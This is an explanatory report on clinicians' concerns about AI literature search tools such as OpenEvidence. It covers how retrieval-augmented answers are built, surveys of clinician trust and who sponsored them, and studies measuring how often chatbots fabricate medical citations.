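# Clinician concerns about accuracy, provenance and accountability in AI tools for medical literature search

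## What happens when a clinician asks an AI tool for medical evidence?

An AI literature search tool is a generative AI system that a clinician uses to find and summarise medical evidence. The clinician types a question in ordinary language, and seconds later the tool returns a few paragraphs with references to journal articles or guidelines. The tool writes its answer using a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Disputes about these tools mostly concern whether the answers are right, whether a reader can trace them to a source, and who is accountable when a wrong answer affects a patient's care.

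Some companies build AI tools, such as OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and ClinicalKey AI, only for health professionals. Clinicians also use general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini for medical questions. The two kinds of tool differ more in their sources and packaging than in their underlying technology, since specialised tools also run on language models and general-purpose models can search the web.

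### Looking up evidence before generative AI

Long before these tools appeared, clinicians lacked the time to answer all their questions. Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical questions in primary care*, cite earlier research in which clinicians raised at least one question for every two patients and searched for answers to fewer than half of them. Many do not start a search if they expect it to take more than about 90 seconds. Clinicians' own accounts are more positive, with 88% of respondents to the survey *Unanswered clinical questions* saying that they often or always pursued an answer.

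Those who did look usually asked a colleague first, then turned to PubMed, the free database of the US National Library of Medicine. PubMed passed 35 million entries in December 2022, according to the library's *PubMed Milestone* (2022). It holds citations and abstracts, with links to the full articles where these exist elsewhere, as the library's *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations* explains. A search therefore produces a list, and the clinician still has to pick out the relevant papers, open them, judge their quality and decide whether they apply to the patient. A medical librarian can do the searching, but seldom within the length of an appointment.

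For edited references such as UpToDate, experts do much of that work in advance. They read the studies on a topic, write a summary with recommendations, and update it. Viegas Dias and colleagues collected 206 usable questions from doctors in two Lisbon practices and had two researchers look for the answers. The researchers answered 187 of them using only three edited references (UpToDate, DynaMed and BMJ Best Practice). The median search time was 3.5 minutes, more than twice as long as many clinicians will spend looking for an answer.

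In *Examining the role of MEDLINE as a patient care information resource*, Dunn, Marshall and colleagues (2017) analysed 14,544 survey responses from hospital staff, each about one real patient situation. Respondents had used an average of 3.5 resources. Those who used more resources also reported more changes to care and more avoided harms, although difficult cases may prompt both more searching and more changes.

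Clinicians also relied on ready-made summaries before AI. In interviews for *Public Access and Use of Health Research*, a community clinic physician described how colleagues read UpToDate and reasoned, "This is what UpToDate says, so this is what I'm doing". A second physician at the same clinic objected that readers never learn where a panel of experts may be biased. Still, editors read each UpToDate page before publication, and every subscriber sees the same text. An AI tool writes a new text for each question, and the clinician who asked is normally the first person to read it.

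The New York Times reported that a doctor named Long first asked OpenEvidence factual questions and later came to regard it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

### One treatment question, step by step

Anupam Jena, a Harvard physician and health policy researcher, told NBC News that clinicians typically ask for the right treatment given a patient's profile, condition and other illnesses (story reposted by beSpacific as *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*). In a hypothetical case, an emergency physician is treating a 74-year-old man who has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes, and is on dialysis for kidney failure. The physician asks the tool which blood thinner to prescribe.

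Specialised clinical tools generally answer a clinician's question by retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, describe OpenEvidence as a tool of this type. Companies disclose little about their own versions, so the description below covers the general method and includes specific details where they are documented.

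The system first rewrites the physician's question as one or more searches, expanding abbreviations and adding synonyms ("anticoagulant" for "blood thinner"). *OpenEvidence* (Paragi, 2026), an assessment for clinicians in Louisiana that rests partly on company statements, describes a central "conductor" model that interprets the question and passes it to one of more than 160 subspecialty models. An error at this stage is hard to see later because if the rewritten search drops the word "dialysis", for example, everything that follows may be accurate but concern the wrong patients.

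The next step is retrieval. Software has already cut each document in the collection into passages and converted each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and looks for the passages whose lists are nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the question's list *q* and the passage's list *d*, *q·d* / (|*q*| |*d*|), which reaches 1 when both point in the same direction. Many systems combine this with ordinary keyword matching.

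Retrieval can fail when the right paper is missing from the collection, either because the tool has no licence for it or because it is too new. Paragi gives the example of a cardiologist who asks about a drug combination approved eight months earlier and receives a confident, well-referenced answer based on pre-approval trials, which omits two safety warnings published since. Splitting documents into passages can also cause problems. One passage may contain a trial's result while another contains the sentence listing the excluded patients, and a guideline drawn as a flowchart does not divide neatly into paragraphs. Two standard measures would show how well a system retrieves documents. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returns, and precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Paragi found no published figures on either for OpenEvidence.

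A search may return hundreds of passages, and the system must rank them because only those near the top go to the language model. A passage's closeness in meaning to the question is a poor guide to its quality. A small observational study whose wording matches the question can outrank a large systematic review, and a superseded guideline can outrank its replacement. In July 2026, OpenEvidence launched a feature that grades the literature by GRADE, an established scheme for rating medical evidence and recommendations (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). Readers can use these grades to weigh the papers on the screen, but can't tell from them whether the ranking left out a better paper.

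The model then receives the question and the selected passages and writes the answer word by word. It may state a finding more firmly than the passage does, merge two trials of different populations, or fill a gap with material from its training. Suppose the top-ranked trial compared two blood thinners only in people with working kidneys. A fluent answer can apply the result to a man on dialysis without mentioning that the trial didn't include such patients.

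A restricted collection keeps bad documents out of the retrieval step but does not control how the model summarizes good ones, though some vendors say it removes this danger. UpToDate Expert AI draws only on UpToDate's own expert-written content, and Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* reports the claim by its maker, Wolters Kluwer, that this eliminates the chance of hallucination (invented content). However, Wolters Kluwer's own *Building the GenAI Bridge* describes every output of generative technology as a probability, not a fixed truth.

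Finally, the system attaches references. In one common design, the software numbers the passages, the model writes those numbers into its text, and the software replaces each number with a full reference from the database. In another, a separate program matches the finished sentences to passages. Both designs can attach a reference to the wrong sentence, or make one reference appear to support three claims when it bears on only one. According to Paragi, OpenEvidence rejects any response that it cannot link to a source. That rule ensures that each response has a source, but not that the source supports it. Paragi also reports that the tool never answered "I don't know" to a set of difficult specialist examination questions, so the rule evidently still allows confident answers on thin evidence.

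### Answering from memory

A language model can also answer without retrieving any documents. It then relies on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, none of which corresponds to a paper that a reader could open. When asked for a reference, it generates a likely surname, journal and year in the same way it generates any other text. The result is often correct for a famous trial, which the training text mentions thousands of times, but may not match any published paper for an obscure one. The model also has no information about studies published after its training data ended.

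With retrieval, the software can copy the reference from a database record, but the model still writes the sentence before it. A general-purpose model with web search may also take one statement from a page it has just fetched and the next from its parameters, with nothing in the text to show which is which.

### Provenance and citation failure

Provenance is the traceable path from a statement in an answer back to the document and passage it is based on. Wolters Kluwer calls it a clinical requirement. The company has a commercial reason to think so, since it sells a reference work with named authors. The point holds regardless, because a clinician who can't open the passage must take the claim on trust. An answer's verifiability is how easily a reader can check it this way. A link to the exact paragraph is much more useful at the bedside than a link to an eighty-page guideline.

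The path can break in three ways, here with the dialysis patient as the example.

| Failure | Definition | In the example | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A reference to a publication that does not exist | A trial of blood thinners in dialysis patients that nobody ever ran | A search for the title |
| Bibliographic error | A wrong detail (title, author, year, identifier) in a reference to a real publication | A real trial with an identifier that opens a different paper | A comparison with the database record |
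| Unsupported citation | A reference to a real publication that does not back the statement beside it | A real trial that excluded dialysis patients, cited for advice about them | Reading the paper, sometimes the full text |

Retrieval protects well against fabricated citations, fairly well against bibliographic errors, and much less against unsupported citations, where the paper exists but doesn't support the claim. A clinician has to read the source to detect these, because checking that the paper exists rules out only fabrication, which retrieval already makes less likely.

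### Who asks, and what they ask

On 15 October 2026, *JAMA* published an analysis by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of how clinicians use OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* presents it as the first of its kind, although Qiu, Tang and colleagues had already used large-scale query data in *Physician Use of Large Language Models* (2025). The cross-sectional study described existing use, with no comparison group or intervention. It covered about 271 million queries sent by 952,008 verified US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Physicians made up 58.4% of the users and sent 63.5% of the queries, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and others accounted for the rest.

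Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over the period. *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports that average queries per active user rose from 18.0 to 39.5 a month, which works out to nearly 28 million questions in June 2026. Physicians within ten years of graduation were overrepresented among users, at 2.54 times their share of the workforce. OpenEvidence representatives had told NBC News that roughly 650,000 US doctors actively used the tool, but Patel and colleagues counted 556,200 physicians over the whole thirty months. Different counting rules may explain the gap.

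The researchers used a language model to sort clinicians' queries by purpose and topic. Gesund.at reports that there were 38.8 million queries. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9%. Treatment and management was the largest category at 33.1%, followed by drug information at 14.1% and diagnosis at 13.9%. The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence* that most published evaluations of these tools concern diagnosis and licensing examinations, so researchers have tested the most common use least.

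Many questions fell outside the asker's own specialty, from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians. Part of that spread probably comes from how questions were classified, because almost any question an emergency physician asks about a heart or a kidney would be assigned to another specialty. About half of the respondents to the earlier *Unanswered clinical questions* had also met important questions outside their expertise, but that figure counts clinicians and the *JAMA* figure counts queries, so the two do not show a trend. Questions outside a clinician's specialty matter for verification because an emergency physician treating a dialysis patient is less likely than a kidney specialist to notice that a trial left such patients out.

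Patel and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether they improved patient outcomes. In the essay *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Azra Bihorac adds that researchers rarely measure how often clinicians check an answer against its source, or whether they keep checking as their trust grows.

The study also has ties to OpenEvidence. Three of its authors work for the company, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses the full text of its journals to OpenEvidence, as EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence strikes content partnership deal with JAMA* reported. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the work, with federal funding. The ties to OpenEvidence give little reason to doubt that use has grown enormously. They would matter far more if the study claimed that the answers are good, which it does not.

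## What worries have clinicians reported?

In June 2026, about 700,000 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence questions, yet most clinicians in most surveys report doubts about AI. They doubt that the answers are right (accuracy), they cannot always see where an answer comes from (provenance), and they ask who will be held responsible if a wrong answer causes harm (accountability). Clinicians often combine these worries in their comments, which is reasonable because a doctor who is responsible for an error needs to be able to find it first.

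### The surveys and who paid for them

Few surveys cover literature search on its own, but several report how many clinicians use AI for it. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked physicians which of 17 uses of AI they had brought into their practice. The most common was summarising medical research and standards of care, chosen by 39% of the 1,342 respondents, up from 13% in 2024. Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, also found that literature search was the most common use, at 35%. In epocrates' *Survey* (2026), the figure was 54% of respondents who use AI. They made up seven in ten of the sample, so this is about 38% of all respondents, close to the other two figures. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) gives higher figures, 54% of doctors and 43% of nurses, perhaps because its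 answer option combined summarising the literature with analysing data.

The publisher Elsevier, which sells ClinicalKey AI, has asked clinicians what would make them trust such tools. It reported the results in *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey* (2025) and *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026). Sermo, a social network and polling company for doctors, named a specialised clinical tool in its poll, *How OpenEvidence AI is transforming clinical decision-making*.

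| Survey | Respondents | Date | Sponsor's interest | Leading worry or request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 1,692 US physicians | 15 January to 2 February 2026 | Represents doctors; publishes *JAMA*, which OpenEvidence licenses | Clear liability frameworks, ranked first of seven regulatory actions |
| Doximity | 3,151 US physicians in 15 specialties | March–April 2025 and November 2025–January 2026 | Makes DoxGPT, an AI tool for doctors | Accuracy and reliability, 71% |
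| epocrates | 519 clinicians | Published April 2026 | Makes a clinical reference app | Accuracy, three in four |
| Wolters Kluwer | 203 US doctors and 152 US nurses | 11–14 March 2026 | Sells UpToDate | Hallucinations, 74% |
| *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey* | 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries | Published July 2025 | Sells ClinicalKey AI | Automatic references, 68% |
| *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* | 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries | Published May 2026 | Sells ClinicalKey AI | Transparent citations of good research, over 60% |
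| Sermo | Sermo members, number not stated | Undated | Sells polling of doctors | Accuracy and misinformation, 44% |

Most of these sponsors gain if doctors conclude that general-purpose models are risky and professional sources are safe. That doesn't make their numbers false, but it influences the questions they ask. Wolters Kluwer, for instance, asked clinicians to rank their reasons for choosing a tool, and one option was that a trusted medical resource had built it "rather than a general tech company". About half ranked that first or second. Doximity went further. Its *Physicians Rating AI Tools* (2026) compared the company's own DoxGPT with OpenEvidence and ChatGPT, and advertised DoxGPT's best scores by specialty. The AMA sells no such tool, but it represents doctors, whom clearer liability rules would protect.

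Two reports from April 2026 show how much survey results can depend on wording. In the epocrates survey, 82% of clinicians cited lack of trust in AI as a problem. Pennic (2026), in *EBSCO Clinical Decisions Report*, reported that 80% of clinicians trust clinical guidance from "evidence-based" AI tools. EBSCO publishes DynaMed, which competes with UpToDate. The EBSCO figure concerns tools that draw on peer-reviewed research and guidelines, while epocrates reported on AI at work in general, which for many respondents means note-writing software. A clinician could easily hold both views, and neither figure is a reliable measure of clinicians' trust in AI literature search tools.

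The samples have weaknesses too. Doximity surveyed its own members and warns that its findings may not hold for all physicians. Wolters Kluwer's polling firm, Ipsos, recruited from online panels, and the AMA survey was voluntary. People interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. This would inflate the figures for use, but it could raise or lower the figures for worry, because enthusiasts and strong critics both have a reason to reply.

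### Accuracy

Accuracy was the top worry in the epocrates, Doximity and Sermo results. In Doximity's results, it ranked first in every age group and all 15 specialties, and paediatricians were the most worried, at 78%. Sermo's figure is lower, at 44%, mainly because of the format. Its answers add up to 100%, which suggests that each doctor could choose only one worry, whereas Doximity let respondents choose as many as applied.

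The Sermo poll is also weaker evidence about OpenEvidence than its title suggests. About 60% of respondents had only vaguely heard of the tool, and another 37% hadn't heard of it. Very few could have used it regularly, so their answers are better read as views on AI evidence tools in general.

Clinicians complain about the confident tone of AI's wrong answers as much as about the errors themselves. An internal medicine physician told Sermo that AI is "annoyingly confident in its wrong answer". Sam Ashoo, who teaches medicine at Florida State University, compared it in an epocrates webinar to a colleague who was "sometimes wrong, but never in doubt". When a human colleague hesitates, the listener learns that the point needs checking. A tool that writes every sentence in the same assured style leaves clinicians without that clue.

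Some of this distrust dates from older products. Ashoo recalled that doctors who tried the early public models found invented content and "fake links", and that the bad first impression has been hard to overcome. Others report problems in practice, including a GP who told Sermo that some of the AI-generated information they tried to use in patient care was "false or outdated". Opinion surveys cannot show how often today's tools make such mistakes, which would have to be measured directly.

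Prejudice against machines does not seem to explain all of clinicians' distrust. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared summaries by headache specialists with summaries by several language models. Clinicians preferred the specialists' summaries even though they could not reliably tell which were which. Their preference must therefore have come from something in the text, though headache medicine is a narrow field.

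### Provenance

Specialists in medical evidence were worrying about provenance before most clinicians had an AI literature search tool. In March and April 2023, Yun, Marshall and colleagues interviewed 16 experts from five countries for *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models* (2023). The experts specialised in systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question. Each read up to three machine-written reviews, including one on a topic they had recently worked on. All of them found at least some of the texts almost indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance.

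When clinicians looked more closely at the AI-generated text, they could not trace its contents to their sources. A guideline developer wanted each piece of data linked to a trial and a published paper, so that "we can track it all the way back". A journal editor said of a systematic review mentioned in the text, "I dunno if it exists". A professor who read the text on a familiar topic saw evidence that the professor's own team had not found and conclusions that the team had not drawn.

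The models in those interviews answered without searching the literature. One participant proposed connecting them to PubMed search and highlighting the source of each piece of information, which is close to what specialised clinical tools now offer. This change has addressed part of the 2023 complaint. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed fabrications among 4,979 citations, though they did not test whether the papers supported the claims.

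Clinicians still say that references matter to them. In *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey*, 68% said that automatic references would raise their trust in a clinical AI tool, 65% said the same of training on high-quality, peer-reviewed content, and 64% of using the latest resources. These figures are too close for their order to mean much. Over 60% endorsed references again in 2026, but that item combined transparent citations with high-quality, peer-reviewed research, so clinicians who care only about the quality of the research would also agree with it. The 2025 and 2026 figures therefore do not show a fall in demand for references.

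Wolters Kluwer found that 72% of doctors and 59% of nurses wanted sources shown clearly within their workflow. About half of clinicians wanted a tool to explain its reasoning in detail.

Citing sources addresses only some of clinicians' concerns. epocrates points out that a clinician can fairly easily check an answer about a particular guideline or study, while a summary of a wide field is much harder to substantiate. A psychiatrist asked Sermo "who is preparing the database?", a question about the documents a tool could have used but did not. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 72% of clinicians, and 77% of doctors, feared that sponsorship could bias a tool's answers. Links cannot relieve either of these fears because they lead only to sources the tool selected, and clinicians are worried about how those sources were chosen.

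Clinicians who want references may not be able to judge their quality. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations.

### The physician as filter

Interviews give a better idea than surveys of how doctors decide whether to believe an answer. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, had 22 US generalist physicians work through three mock cases with ChatGPT-4 and then asked them about it. The researchers organised what they heard around the idea of the "physician as filter", made up of four themes:

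- Physicians see clinical decision-making as problem-solving, in which they apply knowledge they already hold to information they gather from outside.
- They place the chatbot on a continuum with their other sources of information.
- Their trust in its output depends on their own clinical knowledge.
- They understand the decision itself as fitting general knowledge and context to one person.

The physicians had limited trust in the chatbot overall, especially when it gave no references. They used their knowledge and experience to pick out what was relevant in its output.

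This kind of filter is weakest on questions outside the doctor's own specialty, such as the emergency physician's question about dialysis, where the doctor most needs the tool. Clinicians send OpenEvidence many such questions. epocrates likewise says that clinicians can manage without verification on a highly familiar subject, but much less well on an unfamiliar one. References therefore matter most to readers who cannot judge the answer unaided.

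The study is limited evidence about today's tools. Half of the physicians had three years' experience or less, the cases were invented, and several generations of models have replaced ChatGPT-4. The complaint about missing references is partly out of date, since specialised clinical tools supply them. The finding that trust depends on the doctor's own knowledge should stay relevant for longer, because it is about doctors rather than a particular model.

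### Accountability

Doctors expect to be blamed for errors made with AI tools. One respondent told epocrates, "Everything still falls on the clinician, but the AI has no accountability." An orthopaedic surgeon told Sermo that the signature on the report "is always MINE", and a GP on the same network warned that a doctor who follows the tool and fails cannot blame it in court. These are clinicians' expectations of the law, which may or may not be so one-sided.

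Fewer clinicians named liability than accuracy in these two surveys. In the epocrates survey, 45% named liability, which was grouped with regulatory uncertainty, and 16% chose liability in the single-choice Sermo poll. The AMA result looks different because physicians were asked to rank seven regulatory actions by how far each "would increase trust in AI and the likelihood that you adopt AI tools". Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, 3.0, and 31% of the 1,419 who answered put them first. If physicians had no preference among the seven actions, each would average 4.0. Monitoring of products after release ranked second, at 3.4.

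That list did not include better accuracy, so the ranking does not show that doctors care more about lawsuits than about wrong answers. In the same survey, 88% of respondents called validation of safety and efficacy important. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among the top requirements for adoption.

The experts of 2023 were concerned less with the law than with who would answer for errors and correct them. A journal editor told Yun and colleagues that when errors come to light in a published review, "we need to go back to people" and ask them to correct it. The editor could not see how this would work for a machine-written text. An epidemiologist asked of the model, "Is that really accountable for anything?" Correction is harder still when an AI tool writes a new answer for each question, because there is no published text to correct.

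Clinicians disagree about who should carry the responsibility. Sermo polled 116 US clinicians within five hours on 30 July 2026 for *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up*. In the poll, 29% chose regulators and 27% chose physicians, a difference of two or three people. Nearly 89% thought developers should share responsibility, but that question was about patients harmed after following AI advice themselves, so the result is only suggestive for literature search.

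Only 27% of the clinicians in the Wolters Kluwer survey knew of a published policy on generative AI at their workplace. Of those, 22%, or about 6% of all the clinicians surveyed, said the policy set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools.

Accountability also affects how much doctors benefit from accuracy. In Nuffield Trust's *AI*, British GPs feared that they would miss errors introduced by AI and be responsible for the resulting harm. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes an "accountability paradox" among physicians who reviewed AI-drafted reports on patients, because their professional responsibility obliged them to verify everything, however accurate the AI was. Those reports summarised patient data, not journal articles, but the same reasoning applies to literature search. If doctors must check every answer, a more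 accurate tool reduces harm but not checking time. Reducing that time requires making answers easier to check, which depends on provenance.

### Other countries and professions

British GPs are the best-covered group outside the United States, and their order of worries differs from the American one. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* draws on 2,108 GPs' answers to its questions in a 2025 survey by the Royal College of General Practitioners. Professional liability came first both among GPs who did not use AI and among users of tools that their practice had chosen. Among non-users, 89% were concerned about liability and 83% about clinical errors. Among users of practice-chosen tools, the figures were 80% and 69%.

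Part of the difference may come from which uses of AI the GPs had in mind. According to Healthcare Management's *Over quarter of GPs use AI*, among users who described their use, 57% used AI to write notes and documentation and 45% used it for professional development. Literature search was not among the leading uses.

In two other studies, British GPs were unsure about the law. One GP in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* wondered "what impact their use will have on liability for medical errors". *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a study of 1,006 GPs, found that they disagreed about the risk of litigation and about accountability when things go wrong. *General practitioners adoption of generative artificial intelligence* found that 95% of the GPs who used generative AI for clinical tasks reported no professional training in it.

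Evidence from other countries is scattered. *Perceptions of large language models in medical education and clinical practice* surveyed paediatric emergency physicians in Saudi Arabia and found that 60% agreed ChatGPT's medical answers were generally accurate, while 77% said they would trust AI recommendations validated by evidence-based medicine. These findings are compatible with the American worry about accuracy, since a doctor can think most answers are right and still fear the few that are wrong. Italian physiotherapists had less experience with chatbots. In *Knowledge, use and perceptions of artificial intelligence Chatbots among Italian physiotherapists*, two thirds of respondents had never used one in clinical practice, and 12.8% had used one to look for treatment strategies.

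These samples include fewer nurses than doctors, and the nurses are less critical on most measures. HIT Consultant reports that Elsevier's 2025 respondents included 425 nurses and 1,781 doctors, and that Elsevier weighted the answers to give the two professions equal influence. A year later, *Clinician of the Future 2026* found that only 42% of nurses considered current AI tools trustworthy, and that doctors were even less positive. Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds* reports that 51% of nurses rated their institution's governance of AI positively, compared with 27% of doctors.

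Nurses also use AI less at work (41%, compared with 57% of doctors), and they use general-purpose models most often to improve their skills and educate patients. Their milder view may reflect those uses more than greater confidence in AI-written evidence summaries. None of these surveys gives separate figures for pharmacists, who also use OpenEvidence.

### Why clinicians use tools they say they distrust

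Seven in ten epocrates respondents used AI at work, and 82% of all respondents cited lack of trust as a problem. The share was 89% among users, which implies roughly two thirds among non-users. In the British survey, by contrast, users were less worried than non-users on every point. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so neither can show whether using AI makes clinicians trust it less. Worried GPs may have avoided AI, while American users may have seen more of its errors than non-users had. Users in the epocrates survey named more specific problems, such as hallucinations and inconsistent performance.

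Clinicians can call lack of trust a problem and still find AI useful and sometimes rely on its answers, which partly resolves the apparent paradox. In the same survey, 52% of AI users said that AI improves their ability to support patients. In the AMA survey, 76% of physicians saw an advantage for patient care, and 40% were equally excited and concerned. The physicians whom Kerman and colleagues interviewed treated the chatbot as one source among several, not as an authority, and assessed its answers using what they already knew.

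Using an AI tool and checking its answers can save time. In the Lisbon study, researchers took a median of 3.5 minutes to answer a clinical question from edited references. If a clinician can read an AI answer in half a minute, the tool saves time as long as checking takes less than three minutes. But an expert interviewed by Yun and colleagues said that if someone must verify every number, "the efficiency gains may not be worth it". A tool that clinicians don't trust can therefore still be useful, provided that checking is quick and they actually do it.

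In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% of respondents reported verifying AI output, mainly by checking databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or following the source links. However, 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source. The 77% is probably too high, because verifying is the professionally correct answer to give and Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate. Observing clinicians at work would be a better way to measure how often they verify.

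A GP who often uses OpenEvidence told Sermo, "I will take an additional step to verify information if I am suspicious". Many clinicians probably work this way, since nobody has time to open every paper. But the main complaint about accuracy is that wrong answers are worded as confidently as right ones, so clinicians who check only when suspicious will miss errors that seem plausible.

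## How often do the cited papers exist?

The early chatbots that gave many doctors a bad first impression generated references without searching the literature. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites research in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated, often with real authors' names attached to nonexistent titles. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* (Kutluay and Kondil, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-3.5 on medical topics in which 47% of 115 references were fabricated and only 7% were both real and accurate.

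In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2025), librarians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center put 216 questions from clinicians to the hospital's in-house version of GPT-4 in March and April 2024. They did not ask for references, knowing that the model often fabricated them, but many answers included some anyway. Pairs of librarians searched for the 162 references in 66 randomly chosen answers and could verify only 60 (37%). Some of the other 102 may have been real, since not every reference gave enough detail to identify a paper.

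The librarians nevertheless rated 83% of the tool's answers correct, meaning the answers contained every key point in the librarians' own summaries. A model can evidently reproduce findings from the literature without correctly identifying the papers they came from, so a correct answer is no evidence that its references are real.

### Results published in 2026

Two of the 2026 studies switched web search off, which shows what models produce from their parameters alone. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. Although the prompt told the models not to fabricate anything, 85 of the 300 references (28%) did not exist and another 80 had bibliographic errors. The fabrication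 rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots patients' questions about rosacea, a skin disease, and requested sources only after each model had answered. With search off, a list requested afterwards does not show where the answer came from. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied references for all 20 questions, and in the worst answers at least half of the references were fabricated.

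Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) left search available, as it would be for most clinicians. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five medical students each asked the model the same 70 questions, based on American orthopaedic guidelines, and received 2,736 references in total. Of these, 195 (7.13%) were fabricated, 1,350 (49.34%) were correct in every detail, and the remaining 1,191 had at least one bibliographic error. The most common error was a wrong PMID, the number that identifies a paper in PubMed, which affected 37% of all references. Titles were wrong in 31%, sometimes because the model had merged the titles of two similar papers.

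Kutluay and Kondil, both orthopaedic surgeons, asked ChatGPT-5.3 for three references on each of 15 steps in treating open fractures (broken bones with a wound at the break). They found that 11 of the 45 references were fully accurate and 19 were real but flawed, and they could not verify the other 15. Eight of the 11 accurate references were to the same review article, so the model cited only four different papers without a mistake. These results come from one session, so another might have gone differently.

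The results were much better in a cardiology study. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and three research tools (Elicit, Consensus and Scite) on four topics in cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. They found no fabricated citations in lists of up to ten references. When they asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists, 10 of its 59 references (17%) were fabricated.

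*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by thirteen librarians. OpenEvidence gave them no fabricated citations. The fabrication rate was 3% for Perplexity, 27% for Claude, 42% for Copilot, 63% for Gemini and 70% for ChatGPT. After the librarians removed duplicates, ChatGPT's rate rose to 81%, because it had repeated its real references more than its fabricated ones. All the fabricated papers had titles that looked relevant to the question.

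*Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* (De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues, November 2026) is a cross-sectional comparison of four free chatbots. The researchers requested 360 articles in Italian and received 190, of which 128 matched a real publication exactly. The resulting 36% success rate is a poor measure of fabrication because it also counts error messages, web pages and videos as failures. Only 22 of the 190 articles (12%) matched no publication. Grok had the most exact matches, 71 of its 82 articles, and Meta AI had none.

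In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) put six common questions about general surgery to nine chatbot versions on a single day. Five versions gave no fabricated citations. The fabrication rate was 1.9% for ChatGPT-5, 25% for DeepSeek's DeepThink mode and 34% for Grok 3.

| Study | Tools and access | Test date | Web search | References checked | Checked by | Fabricated or not found |
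|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, paid | February–March 2026 | Available, use not recorded | 2,736 | One student per answer, in PubMed | 7.13% |
| Ettien and colleagues | Six chat tools, mostly free | August–September 2024 | Not reported | 1,004, plus those from OpenEvidence | Librarians, in PubMed, journals and the web | 0% to 70% |
| Di Febo and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite, free | August 2025–January 2026 | On | 565 in short lists, 59 in long ones | Investigators, by identifier and title | 0% in short lists, 17% in long ones |
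| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4, paid | 10 March 2026 | Off | 300 | Two blinded specialists, in four databases | 28.3% |
| Kutluay and Kondil | ChatGPT-5.3, paid | March 2026 | Available, use not recorded | 45 | Two surgeons, mainly in PubMed | 33.3% |
| De Caro and colleagues | ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI, Perplexity, free | 24–25 March 2026 | Not reported | 190 | Three blinded researchers, mainly in Scopus and Google Scholar | 12% |
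| Sidhu and colleagues | Nine versions of five chatbots | 20 August 2025 | Not reported | 1,249 | Not reported | 0% to 34% |
| Uçar and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, free | 22–24 December 2025 | Off | 298 | One nursing specialist, in PubMed and Google Scholar | Up to 58% in a single answer |

Newer versions have since replaced all the general-purpose models named in the table, so none of these rates measures what clinicians use now. Some were out of date well before publication. Ettien and colleagues published in October 2026, but their librarians had tested ChatGPT two years earlier, mostly with GPT-4o mini, so the 70% is not a current figure. De Caro and colleagues ran their tests in March 2026, but the models they name as behind the free services, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3, were already old. The Vanderbilt figure is for GPT-4. The most recent ChatGPT results,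 for GPT-5.3, are not reassuring.

### Why the rates run from zero to over half

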